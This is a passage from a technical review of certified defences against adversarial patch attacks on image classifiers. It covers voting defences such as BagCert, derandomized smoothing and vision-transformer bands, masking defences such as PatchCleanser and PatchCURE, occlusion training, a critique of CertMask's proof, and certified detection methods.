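Turning scores into votes makes training harder because a vote usually doesn't change when its score moves slightly. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Metzen and Yatsura kept the hard votes when computing the answer but used the gradient of a smooth curve to adjust the weights. They also rewarded the network for a larger lead in votes, up to a chosen limit, to train it directly for certification.

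On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy, about twice the certified accuracy of interval bounds. It certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one GPU. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, its certified accuracy was only 22.9%.

### Letting bands of the image vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, obtained local votes from an ordinary network. They hid all of the image except a vertical band s pixels wide and had the network classify the visible part, moving the band one pixel at a time through every position. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image 32 pixels wide gives 32 bands. The method outputs the label with the most votes.

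A patch affects a band's vote only if the two overlap. If the patch starts at column i and is m pixels wide, the overlapping bands are those that start anywhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1. There are

Δ = m + s − 1

of them. At worst, each one switches from the true label to the same rival. The true label then loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, which reduces the lead by 2Δ. The winner is therefore safe if its lead over every other label is greater than 2Δ.

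For bands 4 pixels wide and a patch 5 pixels wide, Δ is 8, so the lead must be greater than 16. Suppose the 32 bands vote 25 to 7 for the true label. The lead is 18, and even if 8 bands switch, the true label still wins 17 to 15. With a vote of 23 to 9, the lead is only 14, and 8 switched bands would make the true label lose 15 to 17, so the rule gives no certificate. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a 16–16 tie. The method breaks ties in favour of the label listed first, and it issues a certificate if that is the true label.

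BagCert's check is tighter because it accounts for where the votes are. The band rule assumes that all 8 bands touched by the patch originally voted for the true label. But in the 23 to 9 case, the nine rival votes might be spread so that any 8 neighbouring bands include at least two of them. A patch could then switch at most 6 votes, and the true label would still win 17 to 15. When Metzen and Yatsura compared the two rules on the same BagCert models, checking each patch position raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet, without changing any predictions.

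Derandomized smoothing takes its name from an earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, a form of randomized smoothing that showed the network a random selection of scattered pixels and protected against changes to any small set of pixels. On pictures of handwritten digits, the earlier defence kept 45 of 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10⁷³ selections. It could try only a sample of these, so its certificates were probabilistic. Derandomized smoothing can try all 32 bands, so its certificates are deterministic. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 50.4% with randomly sampled bands to 57.4%, because the defence no longer needed to allow for sampling error.

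Because a patch is compact, a band is also less likely to overlap it than scattered pixels are. If a network is given 25 scattered pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, there is about a 46% chance that at least one lies inside a 5 by 5 patch. A band 4 pixels wide contains 128 pixels, five times as many, but overlaps the patch in only 8 of 32 positions, or 25%. The scattered-pixel defence certified 13.3% of images at best, although its certificates also covered attackers who could alter any 25 pixels.

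The choice of band width involves a trade-off, which Levine and Feizi measured on CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches.

| Band width | Bands the patch can touch | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5 of 32 | more than 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 pixels | 8 of 32 | more than 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 pixels | 12 of 32 | more than 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 pixels | 15 of 32 | more than 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

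Wider bands contain more of the image, so the network's votes are more often right, but the patch can touch more bands. With 11-pixel bands, the vote has to be almost unanimous to certify a prediction. On separate test images, the version with 4-pixel bands had a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a certified accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 47.8% and 30.3% for interval bounds. Training also took about 2.5 hours instead of 15.4.

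In these tests, the network could also abstain when no label scored above a threshold, or vote for several labels at once. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but it raised certified accuracy on the handwritten digits from 22% to 53%, probably because many bands of those images are completely black and the network would otherwise have to cast a meaningless vote on them.

Levine and Feizi also produced certificates on ImageNet, which earlier work with interval bounds had not done. Their images were 299 pixels wide, with bands 25 pixels wide and patches 42 pixels wide. The patch could touch 66 bands, so the winning class needed a lead of more than 132 votes. Clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy was 13.9%. Each image required 299 runs of the network, which took about 2.5 seconds of GPU time.

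Metzen and Yatsura object that vertical bands protect well only against patches that are narrow from side to side, and that an attacker has no reason to prefer squares. A strip 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has about the same area as a 5 by 5 square, but it touches 27 of the 32 bands. The winning class's lead would have to exceed 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 votes. BagCert's certified accuracy stayed at 40% or more for every 24-pixel rectangle they tried. Levine and Feizi also tested small square blocks in place of bands. This removes the weakness, but a CIFAR-10 image then needs 1,024 runs instead of 32. Certifying the 10,000 test images took 788 seconds with blocks, 28 seconds with bands and 43 seconds with BagCert.

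### Vision transformers as band classifiers

Much of the later progress came from replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. The transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that describes the square and its position. At that size, a 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. In every layer, self-attention updates each token using information from all the others.

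When only a band of the image is visible, most tokens describe completely hidden squares, so Salman and colleagues removed them. A band 19 pixels wide usually overlaps two columns of squares, which leaves 28 of 196 tokens. The remaining tokens still carry their positions in the image. Part of a transformer's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the computation for self-attention grows with the square of that number, so removing tokens greatly reduces the work for each band. A convolutional network has to process the blank area as well. In the team's tests, transformers classified bands 6 to 22 times faster than convolutional networks of similar size.

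They saved more time by using only every tenth band. With 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch, the patch can then touch 5 of 23 bands, and the winning class needs a lead of more than 10 votes. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 38.3% to 36.9%, while the defence ran ten times faster. It was still about five times slower than one ordinary run of ResNet-50.

Salman and colleagues also expected transformers to be more accurate on bands, because self-attention can connect the top of a band with the bottom in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to do so. With 19-pixel bands and patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, a small transformer certified 31.6% of images and ResNet-50 certified 18.3%. But 19 pixels was a poor choice of width for ResNet-50. When they trained and tested it on 37-pixel bands, it certified about 27%, 6 points below the transformer, so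 roughly half of the original gap came from the band width.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, used each network without further changes and found that whether transformers or convolutional networks certified more images depended on network size. On 37-pixel bands, a small transformer certified 28.1% of images and the convolutional ResNet-50 certified 21.9%, but a large convolutional network certified 36.7% and a transformer of about the same size certified 31.9%. Salman and colleagues had found the reverse for large networks, where the convolutional one certified 28.8% and the transformer 38.2%. The two groups trained their models differently and used different large convolutional networks, so the results don't establish which design is inherently more accurate on bands at that size. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the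 large transformer was about four times faster than the large convolutional network, but the small transformer was slower than ResNet-50, probably because it still processed the hidden parts of the image.

Chen and colleagues then improved the transformer's performance on the task by changing its training. Their method, ECViT, trains the network to fill in missing parts of an image as well as name the object, using progressively less of the image. The network first receives about 60% of the image and predicts tokens for the whole. It then receives 30% and predicts 60%, and finally receives only the narrow band and predicts 30%. Chen and colleagues also restricted self-attention to the tokens within each band, so that several bands could go through the network together without affecting one another.

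With these changes, the large transformer's certified accuracy rose from 31.9% to 41.7% and its clean accuracy from 74.7% to 78.6%. It processed 1,024 images in 40 seconds instead of 137. A version trained with only the first of the three stages already reached 38.8% certified accuracy, so the gradual narrowing accounted for only part of the improvement.

ViP, another defence of this kind, also has a transformer vote on partial views of the image. Xiang, Wu and colleagues compared ViP with the earlier methods while evaluating *PATCHCURE*, which combines small receptive fields with masking. The figures below are for the most robust version of each method on ImageNet, with one square patch covering 2% of the image. They describe the field from 2020 to 2022 rather than the best results available now.

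| Defence | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 2020 | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 2020 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 2020 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| BagCert | 2021 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 181.4 |
| Smoothed ViT (Salman and colleagues) | 2021 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| ViP | 2022 | 75.8% | 40.4% | 0.8 |
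| ECViT (Chen and colleagues) | 2022 | 78.6% | 41.7% | 2.3 |

An undefended transformer processed 192 images per second on the same equipment, so the three most accurate defences were at least 80 times slower. A faster version of ViP processed 7.7 images per second and lost only about 2 points of certified accuracy. The low figure for derandomized smoothing is partly due to how its network was trained. Chen and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 for the same defence and certified 24.7% of images, with a clean accuracy of 64.7%. By 2025, masking-based defences had overtaken voting-based ones at certifying a single label, according to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025). In Xiang, Wu and colleagues' comparison, PatchCleanser certified 61.1%.

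### Why a restricted view costs accuracy

Local voting adds up guesses that are each based on one region, so it can't use evidence that depends on two distant parts of the picture. For example, ImageNet has labels for many dog breeds, and the shape of the ears and the length of the tail might together identify a breed when neither would alone. Votes from regions that show only grass can also be little better than noise.

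Xiang, Wu and colleagues measured this loss in undefended networks. ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 80.1% on ImageNet. BagNet reached 74.7% with receptive fields 45 pixels wide, 73.0% with 33 and 67.3% with 17. Limiting self-attention in transformers to strips 32 pixels wide reduced clean accuracy from 83.7% to 79.4%, and limiting it to squares of 32 by 32 pixels reduced accuracy to 72.7%.

Widening the bands doesn't always reduce certified accuracy, even though a patch can then affect more votes. When Salman and colleagues increased the band width from 19 to 37 pixels for their largest transformer, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, while certified accuracy stayed at about 38%. The wider bands seem to have produced enough additional correct votes to make up for the larger lead needed for certification.

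That lead explains much of the remaining gap between 73.2% and 38.2%. With 37-pixel bands, a 32-pixel patch can touch 68 of the 224 bands, so the winning label must lead by more than 136 votes. If only two labels receive votes, the winner needs at least 181. A picture with 150 correct votes would then get the right label but no certificate. Some of these pictures may well be safe, because the proof assumes that a patch controls the vote of every band it touches, even if the band contains only one column of its pixels.

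## How can masking prove that a patch fails?

The voting defences give a network small pieces of an image, one at a time, whereas masking blanks out one window in each copy of the image and leaves the rest visible. An ordinary classifier can therefore still combine evidence from distant parts of the scene. If the window in one copy hides the whole patch, the attacker can't influence that copy's label. However, the defender doesn't know which copy this is, and the attacker may be able to make all the others agree on a wrong label.

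### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser (Xiang et al.) solves this problem by masking the image twice. The defence works with any classifier F and uses only the labels that F returns. It needs a covering mask set M, a fixed set of masks whose windows are placed so that every allowed patch lies wholly inside at least one of them. Each mask m is a grid with zeros inside its window and ones elsewhere, so x ⊙ m is the image x with that window blanked out.

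In the first round, F classifies one masked copy for each mask in M. The algorithm then has three exits:

1. If all the copies have the same label, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label and examines each copy that has a different one. It adds every mask in M to that copy, one at a time, and classifies the results. If all these two-mask copies keep the label of the copy they came from, it returns that label.
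3. If no copy passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a photograph of a dog contains a patch that makes the classifier answer "cat", and the set has 36 masks. One mask hides the whole patch, and the classifier labels that copy "dog". Another hides half the patch, and the classifier happens to label that copy "fox". It labels the other 34 copies "cat". The algorithm then adds each of the 36 masks in turn to the "dog" and "fox" copies. The patch stays hidden in the "dog" copy, so all 36 results are "dog". The "fox" copy changes to "dog" when the second mask hides the patch, so it fails the test. The algorithm returns "dog", whereas a majority vote over the first 36 copies would have returned "cat" by 34 votes to one each for "dog" and "fox".

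### The proof, exit by exit

The guarantee depends on a condition that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. For a clean image x with true label y, it requires that

F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every m₀ and m₁ in M.

The two masks may be the same, so the condition includes all the one-mask copies. By their theorem, if M covers every allowed patch and x meets this condition, the algorithm returns y for every patched version x′ of the image.

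The patched image x′ differs from the clean image x only inside the patch, so any mask m that hides the patch makes the two identical (x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m). This is why the condition, which concerns only the clean image, also fixes the label of every patched copy in which at least one mask hides the patch.

The first exit could return a wrong label only if every one-mask copy of x′ had that label. This is impossible, because at least one mask hides the patch, and that copy has the label y.

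The second exit can return a wrong label only if some copy keeps that label under every second mask. But one of the second masks hides the patch, which makes the result identical to a two-mask copy of the clean image. The model therefore labels it y, so the wrong label fails the test.

The third exit could return a wrong label only if that label were the most common in the first round and no copy with a different label had passed the second. But the copy whose first mask hides the patch has the label y, which differs from the most common label, so the algorithm examines it. Its two-mask copies are identical to those of the clean image, which all have the label y. The algorithm would therefore have returned y at the second exit, before reaching the third.

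This argument doesn't depend on the pattern in the patch or on how the attacker found it, so the guarantee covers adaptive attackers. To certify a labelled image, the defender classifies its one-mask and two-mask copies and checks that every predicted label is correct. If any label is wrong, the image gets no certificate, although it may still be safe. For example, two masks together might hide the whole dog and produce a wrong label, but the attacker would still have to find a patch that exploits this. The check also has to start from a clean image. Zhou and colleagues prove that it always fails on an image whose prediction a patch has already changed.

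### How many masks, and how large?

If each mask were the same size as a 32 by 32 pixel patch, the set would need 37,249 masks, one for each position of the patch, and a certificate would require about 694 million two-mask copies of the image. Larger masks each cover many patch positions, so the set needs fewer of them.

Let n be the side of the image, p the side of the patch and a the number of masks along each axis. Xiang and colleagues calculate the stride s, which is the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next, and the side w of each mask as

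s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / a⌉ and w = p + s − 1.

The second formula ensures that there are no gaps between the patch positions that consecutive masks cover. A mask that starts at column c hides every patch that starts between columns c and c + w − p, which equals c + s − 1. The next mask starts at column c + s and hides patches that start from that column onward.

With n = 224, p = 32 and a = 6, a patch can start at any of 193 columns. Dividing 193 by 6 and rounding up gives a stride of 33, so each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it stays inside the image. The first mask hides patches that start at columns 0 to 32, the second hides those that start at columns 33 to 65, and so on to column 192. Using the same six positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks. There are 630 pairs of different masks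 and 36 single masks, so a certificate requires 666 distinct masked copies of the image.

Each mask has four times the area of the patch and hides about 8% of the image, so two masks hide at most 16%. The masks overlap a great deal, but only patches that start at columns 160 to 164 fit inside two of them along the same axis. For about 95% of patch positions, just one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch. The attacker may then influence as many as 35 of the 36 labels in the first round, so the defence can't rely on a vote.

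In the original tests on ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image. Its certified accuracy was more than twice that of PatchGuard, the best earlier defence tested, and its clean accuracy was less than one percentage point below the undefended transformer's 84.8%. PatchCleanser scores slightly lower in later comparisons, 82.5% and 61.1%, because they use a transformer that was not pretrained on a larger set of photographs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels.

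Certified accuracy varied widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the test images of Appenzellers, a Swiss breed of dog. ImageNet has labels for three similar Swiss breeds, so a mask over the wrong part of the animal probably removes the detail that distinguishes them. Certified accuracy was also generally lower for small objects, which a single mask can hide completely.

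Larger patches need larger masks, and certified accuracy falls as the masks hide more of the scene. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against 64-pixel patches and 20.5% against 112-pixel patches, which cover a quarter of the image. A defender who is unsure of the patch size can assume a larger one, but this lowers certified accuracy. Clean accuracy barely drops, staying above 80% even with masks large enough for a 112-pixel patch.

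The theorem holds for any covering mask set, so the method also works for other patch shapes. Xiang and colleagues showed that every rectangle taking up at most 1% of the image fits inside at least one of six rectangles, ranging from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5. Using masks for all six, they certified 49.8% of 500 ImageNet pictures, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a square of that area.

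To defend against two separate patches, each mask has to be a pair of windows, and certifying an image requires checking combinations of up to four windows. With the 36 windows above, that would mean 66,711 masked copies per image. In a test on 500 images, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image and 63.2% against a single patch that covered 2%.

### Speed against robustness

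Even when there is no patch, PatchCleanser has to classify every one-mask copy before it can return a label. On one GPU, a vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per image without a defence and 672.4 milliseconds inside PatchCleanser with 36 masks, about 40 times as long. Using four masks cut the time to 78.8 milliseconds, but each mask then had to be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the image, so certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.7%.

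These times are for clean images, most of which need only the first round. An attacker can slow the defence by causing many disagreements, since the second round may have to classify all 666 copies. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant, challenger masking, that avoids this slowdown. It takes two one-mask copies with different labels, the current candidate and a challenger, then applies both masks to the image and classifies the result. If the new label matches the challenger's, the challenger replaces the candidate. Otherwise the algorithm discards the challenger.

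On an image with two-mask correctness, a mask that hides the patch never loses such a contest, because the network gives the true label to every copy that includes that mask. Each contest eliminates one mask, so 36 masks require at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs of the network. The condition for certification is the same as in double masking, so certified accuracy is also the same. Clean accuracy is slightly lower because a single two-mask copy can overturn a correct label, which in double masking requires all 36 to agree.

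In PatchCURE, Xiang, Wu and colleagues reduced the computation much further by applying the masks inside the network. They split a transformer with 12 attention layers into two parts. In the first part, they restrict self-attention to small groups of tokens, so that a patch can affect only the groups it touches. The defence runs this part once per image and applies double masking to the resulting grid of features, using masks large enough to hide every feature the patch could have reached. It then runs only the second part on each masked grid. The same proof applies to features as to pixels, because a mask that hides all the affected features leaves the same grid as it would for the clean image.

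Moving the split later in the network makes the defence faster, because each masked grid has fewer layers left to pass through. If the first part contains all 12 attention layers, the second is only an average and a linear classifier, so running it dozens of times adds almost nothing to the total time. The figures below are for ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image. The PatchCURE versions restrict attention to vertical strips 32 pixels wide.

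| Defence | Restricted layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE | 12 of 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE | 9 of 12 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE | 6 of 12 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE | 3 of 12 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 0 of 12 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
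| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 0 of 12 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as fast as the undefended transformer, yet it certifies more images than any of the voting defences, including those that process fewer than three images per second. Slower versions of PatchCURE mainly improve clean accuracy. Reducing throughput to an eighth raises certified accuracy by less than 4 points.

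The width of the strips explains why. A 32-pixel patch can overlap two of the seven strips, so each mask has to hide at least two sevenths (about 29%) of the features, whereas a PatchCleanser mask hides about 8% of the image. A pair of masks can hide more than half the features, wherever the split is. To certify as many images as PatchCleanser, the defence needs smaller masks, and so more of them.

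In tests by Xiang, Wu and colleagues, PatchCleanser's fast setting was both quicker and more robust than one of PatchCURE's slower settings, which certified 53.8% of images at 8.3 images per second. This is an exception to their claim that PatchCURE achieves the best accuracy at every speed. PatchCURE is most useful where the defence has to match the speed of an undefended network, such as when processing a stream of camera frames. The researchers ran their measurements on a workstation GPU and left tests on the smaller processors found in vehicles and cameras to future work.

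### Training on occluded images

Two-mask correctness depends on how well the classifier recognises partly hidden objects, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that it recognises them well. Xiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their networks with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. They used two squares of 128 by 128 pixels per image. The proof is valid however the network was trained, because the certification check is run on the finished network.

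The effect varied greatly between tasks. On ImageNet, Cutout raised certified accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1% for the transformer and from 41.6% to 53.0% for ResNet, a convolutional network. On SVHN, where the network has to name a single digit in a photograph of a house number, ResNet's certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3%, while its clean accuracy rose only from 96.6% to 96.9%.

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, noticed that networks trained with Cutout still misclassified some masked copies in which a person could easily recognise the object. A single misclassified copy prevents certification, so they trained on the hardest copies instead of random ones. The hardest pair of masks for an image is the one that gives the true label the lowest probability, and therefore the highest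 loss. Finding it exactly takes 666 runs of the network per training image, which is too slow.

Their method, Greedy Cutout, picks the two masks one at a time. It tries all 36 masks, keeps the one that gives the highest loss, then tries each of the other 35 with it. This takes 71 runs and may miss the worst pair, since two masks that do little harm separately can be harmful together. A faster version starts with nine larger masks, finds the worst of them, and then tries only the four smaller masks that together cover the same area. Doing this for both masks takes 26 runs. The table compares the faster version with random Cutout, using 36 masks for certification.

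| Images and patch size | Network | Certified, random Cutout | Certified, Greedy Cutout | Clean, random Cutout | Clean, Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | transformer | 61.2% | 63.1% | 83.2% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet, 3% | transformer | 58.1% | 62.3% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet, 3% | ResNet | 50.9% | 56.6% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | transformer | 87.9% | 92.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
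| SVHN, 2.4% | transformer | 67.5% | 76.8% | 97.2% | 97.1% |

Saha and colleagues also found that the improvement came from choosing difficult pairs of masks, not simply from training with the same masks that the defence uses. Training ResNet with random pairs from the defence's mask set gave a certified accuracy of 50.3% against 3% patches on ImageNet, slightly less than ordinary Cutout. An approximate search for difficult pairs was almost as good as an exact one. On CIFAR-10, ResNet reached 85.1% with the full search of 666 runs, 84.9% with 71 runs and 84.3% with 26.

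Better training can't certify every image, however. If two masks hide the whole object, the network can use only the background. It may still guess correctly, for instance because fish usually appear in water. The certificate would then still be valid for that photograph, but it would depend on the background.

### Why a central mask defeats a traffic sign

Saxena and colleagues found that PatchCleanser is much weaker on road signs when the network hasn't been trained on occluded images. They tested a ResNet-50, whose certified accuracy was 4.8%, and a small network with five convolutional layers. The small network classified 97.9% of clean signs correctly without the defence, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of them.

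To find the cause, they measured the small network's error rate under each of the 36 masks. Masks at the edge of the image produced errors on about 3% of signs, while the four masks over the centre produced errors on 50% to 59%. Many signs share the same outline and differ only in a small central symbol. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. An attacker's patch need not touch the digits to exploit this, because the defence itself hides them in some of the copies it relies on.

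With these networks, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy on patched signs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.6% without the defence to 74.6% with it, and the small network's fell from 76.1% to 72.8%.

Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on signs, applying two of the defence's 36 masks to every image. They drew one mask at random from the full set. They drew the other from the 16 masks nearest the centre half the time, and from the full set otherwise. The small network's certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5%, almost as large a gain as that of ResNet-50, which reached 60.0%. The small network's clean accuracy with the defence in place fell by 0.6 points.

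It is less clear that Saxena and colleagues' choice of masks matters. PatchCleanser normally includes Cutout training, but they compared their method only with networks that had no occlusion training. The results on house numbers show that ordinary Cutout can produce a gain of similar size on a task where small symbols decide the label. Saha and colleagues also found no advantage in using random pairs of the defence's own masks, although those pairs did not favour the centre. A comparison with Cutout and Greedy Cutout on the same signs would show whether favouring the centre helps.

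The researchers used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images because each certificate takes 666 runs of the network. This is a minor limitation, since sampling error on a figure of 60% is about 2 percentage points either way. They trained each network once per method, so the results don't show how much certified accuracy varies between training runs, but a gain of more than 50 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

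The accuracy figures under attack are weaker evidence, because the attack ignored the defence and used only digital patches, each at one random location. The figures also don't show how the retrained networks recognise a sign whose centre is blank. The networks might use the visible edges of the digits, or background features that happen to go with certain signs in this collection. If they use the background, certified accuracy could be much lower on other roads.

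### Can one round of masking be enough?

*CertMask* (2025) proposes a single round of masking with more overlap. It arranges the masks so that at least k of them cover any allowed patch, then classifies one copy of the image per mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label as the certified prediction. Otherwise it returns the most common label. The idea is that the k copies with the patch hidden will keep the true label while the attacker changes the rest.

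CertMask's reported certified accuracy with a transformer is 75.5% on ImageNet with 2% patches, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, compared with 89.1%. According to the abstract of *CertMask* as published in March 2026, the coverage condition is provably sufficient for certification.

The paper's four theorems are all about geometry. The first gives the conditions under which a mask hides a patch, the second and third give the smallest number of masks that could provide the required coverage, and the fourth shows that one of the two proposed arrangements needs at most twice that minimum. None of them shows that the voting rule returns the true label, so they don't prove that a patch fails. The paper defines certified accuracy as the share of images that pass a certification procedure, but it never specifies that procedure.

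An example constructed for this report shows that the rule can fail. Suppose there are ten masks, k is 2, and the classifier labels every masked copy of a clean stop sign correctly. An attacker then adds a patch. Two masks hide it completely, so their copies keep the label "stop". A third copy also keeps that label, perhaps because its mask hides most of the patch, and the other seven change to "yield". Since neither label appears exactly twice, the rule returns the majority label, "yield". The attack succeeds because three copies keep the correct label instead of two.

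The exact count can also select a wrong label directly. If the photograph shows a yield sign and the attacker changes two of the ten labels to "stop", "stop" appears exactly twice and the rule returns it as certified. With k = 1, the attacker needs to change only one label. That setting has the highest certified accuracy against 3% patches in the paper's comparison of values of k, at 78.6%.

The labels alone can't always identify the right answer, however they are counted. Suppose masks 1 and 2 hide the patch on a stop sign, and the attacker changes the labels of the other eight copies to "yield". Now suppose masks 3 and 4 hide the patch on a yield sign, and the attacker changes only the labels of copies 1 and 2 to "stop". In both cases, copies 1 and 2 are labeled "stop" and the other eight are labeled "yield", but the right answers differ. Any rule that uses only those labels will be wrong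 in one of the two cases, unless a separate proof about the network shows that one of them can't occur.

PatchCleanser's second round can tell the two cases apart by adding mask 3 to copy 1, which has the label "stop". On the stop sign, the label remains "stop" because mask 1 already hides the patch. On the yield sign, mask 3 hides the patch and the label changes to "yield".

A certificate has to exclude every harmful patch, and CertMask's theorems don't, although only experiments can show whether real patches could produce these patterns of labels. Its 75.5% should therefore not count as certified accuracy until someone proves that the voting rule works or replaces it. The figure may reflect a weaker property, which is that all the one-mask copies of a clean image get the right label. Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of ImageNet pictures with an older defence that requires only this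 property and uses one round of masks to raise an alarm without recovering the label. If CertMask's unstated check also requires only this, that could explain why the two figures are similar.

The claim that CertMask needs less computation than PatchCleanser is also doubtful. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number, but CertMask uses many more masks. The 75.5% result comes from 48-pixel masks with k = 6, for which the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Every image would need that many runs of the network, whereas PatchCleanser needs 36 for most clean images and 666 at worst. The CertMask paper reports no running times.

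## What can be guaranteed by a warning, or for an image that may already be patched?

PatchCleanser gives certified recovery, meaning it returns the right label despite the patch. Certified detection guarantees only that any patch that causes a wrong answer also triggers a warning. Because detection doesn't require finding the right label, one round of masking is enough, and more images qualify for a certificate.

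### Why a harmful patch causes a disagreement

In its simplest form, the defence classifies the image as it arrives, then one masked copy for each mask in the covering mask set M. If any copy's label differs from that of the unmasked image, it raises a warning. Otherwise it returns the label they share. A clean image x with true label y gets a certificate if

F(x ⊙ m) = y for every m in M.

If a patch turns x into x′ and makes the model's prediction wrong, then F(x′) ≠ y. Some mask m hides the whole patch, so x′ ⊙ m is identical to x ⊙ m and F(x′ ⊙ m) = F(x ⊙ m) = y. The predictions for the masked and unmasked versions of x′ therefore differ, which triggers a warning. An attacker can avoid the warning only if the model's prediction for x′ stays correct.

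With 36 masks, the check takes 37 runs of the network, compared with 666 for a PatchCleanser certificate. But certified accuracy here is only the share of images for which every patch leads to either the right label or a warning. It isn't a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because an attacker might trigger a warning on every image.

### What the variants certify

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. It makes the mask two pixels wider than the patch and moves it one pixel at a time, so wherever the patch is, every mask in some 3 by 3 block of neighbouring positions covers it completely. A block votes for a label if the network's average confidence in that label, leaving out the lowest of the nine scores, reaches a threshold. The defence warns if two blocks vote for different labels, so an isolated error under one mask causes no alarm. It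 certifies an image if every block votes for the true label.

The threshold controls a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, one setting gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, while another gave 78.8% and 77.6%. Clean accuracy fell so far because McCoyd and colleagues counted a warning on a clean image as an error.

Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of ImageNet images with Minority Reports, an older detection defence, using PatchCleanser's masks. But at a setting that matched PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified only about 60%, much the same as PatchCleanser. In that comparison, detection certified more images than PatchCleanser only when the defender accepted more false alarms.

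*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduced the computation by masking the grid of local features that BagNet produces, so the computationally intensive part of the network runs only once. The defence ignores a disagreement if the masked prediction has low confidence. This prevents some false alarms, but an image can then be certified only if every masked prediction is correct and confident. On ImageNet, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 62.9% to 60.9%.

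Most of the next improvement came from stronger networks. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) used an ordinary vision transformer without retraining it, and hid a region by stopping tokens outside it from attending to those inside. It certified 67.1% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, or 69.4% in corrected results. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) applied the same check to a transformer pretrained to fill in missing parts of images. Its detection mode certified 74.6%, and it also gave the first certificates for detecting two patches.

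PatchCensor and ViP guarantee a warning whenever a patch changes the model's original label, whether or not that label was right. Suppose the model labels an unpatched cliff warning sign as the end of a speed limit. If a patched version gets the same wrong label, the guarantee doesn't require a warning. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ avoid this problem because they certify an image only if its masked copies support the true label.

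None of these defences guarantees that a correct label will come without a warning. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds that guarantee for some images. It runs two recovery defences, a version of PatchCleanser and one that takes a vote among narrow bands of the image. It returns PatchCleanser's label and warns if the two labels differ. If both defences certify a clean image with the same label, no allowed patch can change either label, so CrossCert won't warn.

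CrossCert also warns when PatchCleanser reaches its final step, where it returns the most common label without a guarantee. In the original algorithm, a patched version of a certified image could reach that step even though the returned label was right. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed the second round to examine every one-mask copy, including those with the most common label, so that PatchCleanser always returns a label for such an image before the final step.

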